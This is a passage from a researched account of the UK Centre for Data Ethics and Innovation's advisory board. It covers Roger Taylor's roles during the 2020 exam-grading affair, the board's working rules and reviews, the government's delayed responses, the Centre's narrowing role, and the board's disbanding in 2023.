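In *Written submission from Roger Taylor, Chair of Ofqual*, Taylor defended the original aim of the statistical method. He argued that relying on teachers' assessments alone might make socioeconomic disadvantage worse, and that 89% of respondents to Ofqual's consultation had supported the method's aims. Ofqual had expected a few strange results and had planned to correct them through appeals. According to Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results ‘impossible task', says Ofqual chair*, Taylor also thought the approach had failed to win public confidence even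 where it worked as intended, because students would not accept a lower grade based on a ranking and a prediction.

In June 2021 he went further in an essay for the Centre for Progressive Policy, a think tank, which summarised it in *Ex head of Ofqual argues failure to learn lessons of 2020* (2021). He wrote that "it was human decision making that failed", as The Independent reported, and that blaming the algorithm would hide the real mistakes. Sherwood (2021), in *An A\*, in Reputation Management*, mocked the essay as a loser's version of history along the lines of "But it wasn't my fault!"

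Taylor was right that the main error was the decision to give individuals grades for exams they had not taken. Even with a more accurate algorithm, some students would have failed a test they never sat. But this does not clear Ofqual, because its leaders were among the people who made the decisions. It also does not answer the point about the Centre, whose job was to help public bodies recognise bad uses of algorithms before they caused harm.

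By September Stacey had returned to Ofqual as acting chief regulator, and Ofqual's *Minutes* for 16 September list both her and Taylor. On 24 September both attended the Centre's board meeting, where members discussed the key messages of the bias review. The Centre's minutes mention "a number of new interests" without naming them. They record no discussion of Ofqual, and do not show that either member withdrew while the board considered the review.

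The board agreed that the preface should come from all its members. This may have been to keep the review from appearing under Taylor's name, although the minutes record no reason. It would have been better for him to hand the review to someone else until it was published, but the Centre still had no deputy chair who could take over.

In the preface to the CDEI's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), the board acknowledged that exam results had brought the subject to mainstream attention, but did not mention Ofqual or Taylor's part in the affair as its chair. The board told leaders that they remained accountable for their organisations' decisions whether a person or an algorithm made them, a principle that also applied to Taylor at Ofqual.

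The damage to public trust is harder to measure. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Securing public confidence in algorithms* expressed concern that the affair had damaged confidence in statistical models. The Centre's polling found a smaller change. Before August, 57% of people knew that organisations used algorithms to support decisions about them, and 19% of those people objected in principle even to a "fair and accurate" algorithm. By October, 62% knew, and 23% of them objected.

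### Taylor's departure

Taylor left Ofqual in December 2020 but stayed at the Centre for another six months. In *Reflections from Roger Taylor* (Taylor, 2021), he wrote on 30 June that he was finishing his term as chair that week. He did not discuss the exams, but he advised the government that using AI for high-stakes decisions was "never likely to build public trust". He thought the government should start with everyday problems such as finding training or managing a pension.

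Oliver Dowden, then the Secretary of State, thanked Taylor warmly in the UK government's *Letter from Secretary of State to Roger Taylor* (2021), dated 1 July and published four days later. The letter did not mention the exams. Steerpike, in *Exams farce chief out at top data body*, suggested that the department had released it on a busy afternoon to avoid attention, and linked Taylor's exit to the grading affair.

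There is no good evidence that the exams forced Taylor out of the Centre. He kept the post for ten months after the results and left shortly after the founding members' extended terms were due to end, while DCMS was recruiting a new board. Ministers may still have been glad to replace him. They kept several other founding members, and in September 2021 Dunn agreed to be interim chair while they looked for a permanent one.

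## How the board worked and how its role changed

In its first two years, the founding board approved budgets, helped to choose projects and signed off reports as well as giving advice, although DCMS employed the staff and the Secretary of State had to agree the work programme.

### The board's rules

The board held its first formal meeting on 10 December 2018 at the offices of techUK, a trade association for technology companies. According to the CDEI minutes, members agreed that a decision required two thirds of them to be present and a simple majority of that quorum. With twelve people including Taylor, the quorum was eight, so five votes could be enough. The staff's paper on ways of working also asked for collective responsibility, meaning that all members should support the board's final decisions and warn the chair or the secretariat before taking a different line in public.

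This probably mattered little in practice. The minutes usually record that the board "agreed" something, without a count of votes, and attendance was good. Nine members attended the March 2019 meeting, and all twelve attended in September 2020.

Members also considered broadcasting some meetings or opening parts of them, but they kept board papers closed so that they could receive candid advice and sensitive information. The Centre would publish agendas and minutes, and about two meetings a year would include a structured open session. The board planned eight meetings for 2019, so this was a narrow reading of the government's promise to open meetings where practical. On 6 March, for example, members attended a public engagement event in the morning and then held their ordinary meeting with only staff observing.

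The Centre was sometimes slow to publish the board's minutes. Its list of updates shows that it released the minutes of five meetings, held from September 2019 to March 2020, in one batch, so the September minutes appeared more than six months after the meeting.

The board had a say over the Centre's spending. In December 2018 it approved spending plans for the rest of the financial year, which included public engagement, outside research and an agency to build a website. In March 2019 it agreed the main budget allocations for 2019/20 and a process for approving particular items during the year. Members warned that the budget had little slack, and that if the government asked for significant extra work, the Centre would have to request more money or postpone something else.

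At the April 2019 meeting, board members discussed whether pink was the right colour for the CDEI's branding. They also asked for more time to discuss the substance of the Centre's work as well as its operations.

### Steering the reviews

Small groups of members oversaw the main projects between board meetings. The CDEI minutes for January 2019 name three of them:

- **Online targeting:** Dunn, Hodgson, Stacey and Weller.
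- **Algorithmic bias:** Sargeant and Sharma, with Weller as a secondary member.
- **Analyse and anticipate**, the work on emerging risks and opportunities: Floridi, Stacey and Winston.

The two review groups planned to meet about every six weeks. A fourth group worked on ethical principles, which ministers had dropped from the Centre's terms of reference. The board decided that the Centre should adopt and adapt existing principles instead of writing new ones, and weigh them against each other case by case.

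In the targeting review, members pressed hardest about politics. In January 2019, while staff were narrowing the review's scope, the board wanted to keep political campaigning in it. In April members asked for clearer treatment of elections, pointing out that targeted campaigns are hard to scrutinise because each side may not know what the other is telling voters. The final report, published ten months later, recommended public archives of political adverts, which would help with this problem. It is not clear from the minutes whether the members' comments led to the recommendation.

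The review also drew on public opinion research by the company Ipsos MORI, which held two days of discussions with 147 people across seven locations and surveyed about 2,200 adults online. Early results presented at the CDEI meeting of September 2019 suggested that most groups, including people comfortable with technology, understood little about targeting. They saw benefits in personalised services but worried about vulnerable people.

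A member asked whether the bias review should cover healthcare, but the Centre kept to its original four sectors. In April 2019 the board said that fairness should go beyond the characteristics that equality law protects, and discussed socio-economic status as an example. The exam results made the same issue front-page news in August 2020. By the September 2020 meeting, members wanted the report to state that a technology could be unbiased and still not be fair or ethical.

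The board contributed to the review's delay by agreeing, at the CDEI meeting of 19 March 2020, to postpone publication because of the pandemic. Members still wanted the report ready to publish at any point, and would give their final approval by correspondence. They had agreed on the same procedure for a report on data sharing in December 2019, and used it again for the AI Barometer, which ranked the risks and opportunities of AI in different sectors. According to the CDEI minutes for April 2020, staff would seek the board's approval of the final Barometer by email.

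In November 2020 staff showed the board a draft report for Bristol City Council, which was expanding its use of data. Board members asked for stronger recommendations before the council saw it. According to the CDEI minutes, they also discussed whether working with an organisation amounted to endorsing its project, and thought the Centre might sometimes need to advise a partner to stop.

The board was confident, but the Centre lacked the power to obtain information. In June 2019 it was preparing a short paper on smart speakers, and some of the information it needed was available only from the companies that made and sold them. The CDEI minutes include a suggestion to use the paper as an example of why the Centre needed this power.

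### The government's late reply

The board also tried to get faster answers from ministers. In January 2019 it considered a draft Framework Agreement, which set out how DCMS and the Centre would work together until the Centre had a statutory footing. Hodgson and Stacey had helped with the draft. Members were broadly content with it, but objected to giving ministers six months to respond to recommendations. They believed that select committees received replies within three months, and asked the staff to seek the same limit.

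This request apparently failed. The *CDEI Review of online targeting*, published on 4 February 2020, still gave the government six months to respond.

Ministers then missed the longer deadline of 4 August 2020. On 25 February that year, the DCMS minister Baroness Barran had said that the government would respond by October, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2020). She said this a month before the first national lockdown, so the pandemic probably does not explain the planned two-month delay. The reply came with Dowden's (2021) letter to Taylor on 1 July 2021, almost 17 months after the report. The same letter answered the bias review, about five weeks late.

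The government called its replies "updates" and did not accept or reject the recommendations one by one, but its *Appendix B* (2021) gives enough detail to compare its plans with the Centre's main proposals on targeting.

| The Centre's recommendation | The government's reply |
|---|---|
| Regulate the systems that promote and recommend posts, videos and adverts | The draft Online Safety Bill would make companies assess and manage risks from their recommendation systems, under Ofcom's supervision. It would not cover advertising, which a separate programme would consider. |
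| Create powers to make platforms give independent researchers secure access to data | Ofcom would report on researchers' access and could publish guidance. |
| Make platforms keep public archives of "high-risk" adverts, including those for politics, jobs, housing and credit | Ministers welcomed the archives of political adverts that some platforms had set up voluntarily. They planned to make digital campaign material carry details of its source. |
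| Encourage long-term reform to give people more control over targeting | Ministers planned a voluntary guide to safer design, and a competition code that would require the most powerful firms to offer clearer choices. |

Ministers said that their plans for online safety addressed "a significant number" of the Centre's recommendations. That claim is fair for recommendation systems, where the draft bill was a substantial step, but less convincing for research access and advert archives, where the Centre had asked for requirements and ministers offered a report, guidance and encouragement.

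It is also hard to tell how much the Centre influenced policy. The government was already developing its online safety policy during the review, and said that the Centre's evidence had informed it. Some of that influence may have come through staff talking to officials, long before the formal reply.

The reply on bias was similar. The Centre had proposed requiring public bodies to be open about algorithms that significantly affect important decisions about individuals. Dowden answered that the Centre and the Cabinet Office would develop and pilot transparency measures, but did not commit the government to making them compulsory.

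### Giving up on independence

In its first year the board was preparing for the Centre to become a statutory body. In April 2019 members noted that the government might make this change in the Online Harms Bill, as ministers then called the online safety legislation. They also learned that a statutory body would be expected to leave London, and objected that the Centre needed to be near the people it worked with. In September they discussed which powers to seek, what type of public body the Centre should become and how to fund it outside central government.

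Taylor's emphasis changed too. In February 2019 he told MPs that a statutory footing would make no difference to the board's independence. A year later he stressed to a parliamentary group on data analytics that a statutory footing was important, according to the think tank Policy Connect.

The board's case for independence was in tension with its case for funding. In May 2020, while planning its bid for the next government spending review, the board wanted to show how the Centre could contribute to national priorities such as economic recovery. Members also discussed how to balance independence with closeness to government, according to the CDEI minutes. In September they agreed to keep pursuing independence "in the medium term" and to make more use of their existing freedom to choose partners.

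By then DCMS was shifting its focus to growth and to getting organisations to use data, the main aims of its National Data Strategy of September 2020. In November the board told DCMS officials that the strategy generally left out ethics and suggested giving ethics a clearer role. Meanwhile, the department awarded Boston Consulting Group a £350,000 contract to review the Centre's future, with work running from 11 January to 5 March 2021 (Contracts Finder, 2021). The Centre's whole budget for its first 12 months had been £2.5 million.

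The consultants presented their early findings to the board on 27 January. They thought the Centre would have more impact if it concentrated on particular topics instead of trying to cover every data-driven technology. A survey had found that people who dealt with the Centre thought its work was good but were unsure of its status and role. According to the CDEI minutes, some members argued that making the Centre a statutory body, perhaps answerable to Parliament, would give it permanence and authority.

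On 10 September 2021 John Whittingdale, the minister for media and data, announced that the Centre's main job would now be "operationalising" the government's data and AI policy. This meant working with organisations to put ideas such as transparency and accountability into practice. He said the Centre's status as an expert committee was "adequate" for this role and that the government did not plan to put it on a statutory footing "at this time". The Centre would also stop reporting to Parliament separately from DCMS, according to Hansard.

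The executive director of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation presented the change as a natural next step. In the Centre's *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021), she wrote that the focus in 2018 had been on finding the right principles and frameworks, and that organisations now needed help applying them. Her examples included ethical principles for the Ministry of Defence's use of AI, guidance on recruitment software, and rules for how Police Scotland should govern new technology.

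This was useful work, and a team that helps departments carry out their policies needs less legal independence than one that criticises them. But ministers had chosen the new role themselves, so it explains their decision but is not an answer to the members who wanted the Centre to have permanence and authority. The Centre still had to advise public bodies on sensitive projects, and it might need to tell a partner to stop.

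### A board with a smaller role

The new terms of reference (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2021) clarified the advisory board's position. Members were to support projects, help set priorities, find partners and raise the Centre's profile. They had no responsibility for the Centre's budget, its risk management or the final sign-off of its publications. The founding board, by contrast, had approved budgets, reviewed the risk register at its meetings and approved reports before publication.

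Other rules strengthened the staff and the department. The executive team would work with the chair to assign members to projects and try to settle any dispute with the board. If it failed, the matter would go to a senior DCMS official and, if necessary, to the Secretary of State, who could decide what the staff must do. A minister would attend at least one meeting a year.

The board's first meeting, on 27 October 2021, shows the difference. Julia Lopez, by then the minister responsible, opened it. Staff explained their work on AI assurance (ways of checking that AI systems do what they should), and members split into groups to suggest where the Centre could be useful. Members also proposed a small wording change to the terms of reference, which staff accepted. The CDEI minutes record advice and offers of help, but no decisions on spending or reports.

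Four of the twelve members had served on the founding board.

| Member | Founding member? | Post or field |
|---|---|---|
| Edwina Dunn (interim chair) | Yes | Customer data |
| Baroness (Kate) Rock | Yes | Politics and business |
| Richard Sargeant | Yes | Commercial data science |
| Adrian Weller | Yes | Machine learning research |
| Rumman Chowdhury | No | Director of Twitter's machine learning ethics team |
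| Jack Clark | No | Co-founder of the AI company Anthropic |
| Eddie Copeland | No | Director of the London Office of Technology and Innovation |
| Martin Hosken | No | Chief technologist for cloud services, VMware |
| Jessica Lennard | No | Senior director, Visa |
| Marion Oswald | No | Legal academic, Northumbria University |
| James Plunkett | No | Executive director, Citizens Advice |
| Mimi Zou | No | Law and technology researcher |

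The new board no longer had a philosopher or a bishop, but Chowdhury and Oswald brought more practical experience of ethics. Chowdhury had founded a company that audited algorithms, and Oswald chaired a data ethics committee for West Midlands Police. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation admitted on the day of the announcement that it needed to improve the board's diversity.

The board also included several members from technology companies. techUK said it was delighted to see its member organisations VMware, Twitter and Visa "represented", although under the terms of reference members served in a personal capacity and did not represent their employers.

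Dunn was interim chair from September 2021 until January 2023. In her farewell post (*Edwina Dunn*, Dunn, 2023), she said that members had given the staff contacts and "sometimes fairly robust" feedback. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, succeeded her as interim chair. The Centre later dated his membership from 2021, but he was not among the twelve members announced that September. He probably joined in April 2022, when the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2021) added a new member's biography to its list. Ministers do not appear to have appointed a permanent chair.

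### The end of the board

The advisory board closed on 9 September 2023. At its last meeting, four days earlier, members told Whittingdale they were worried about support for the Centre's work amid competing priorities on AI, according to the CDEI minutes. The government made no public announcement, as The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* revealed later that month. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had taken over the Centre, said that members' fixed terms had ended and that it would now consult a broader group of experts. Viscount Camrose, a minister in the department, gave the same explanation in October when Steven Croft, the bishop on the founding board, asked about the closure, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023). "Sacks" is therefore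 too strong, but the end of the terms only partly explains the closure, because the terms of reference allowed a one-year extension. A former member told Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* (2023) that the board could certainly have continued and had much more to contribute. Lawrence said nobody had discussed the decision with him beforehand. Even in the official farewell, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), Oswald referred to the board's "disbanding" and hoped that the Centre would keep its distinct identity. The department renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024.
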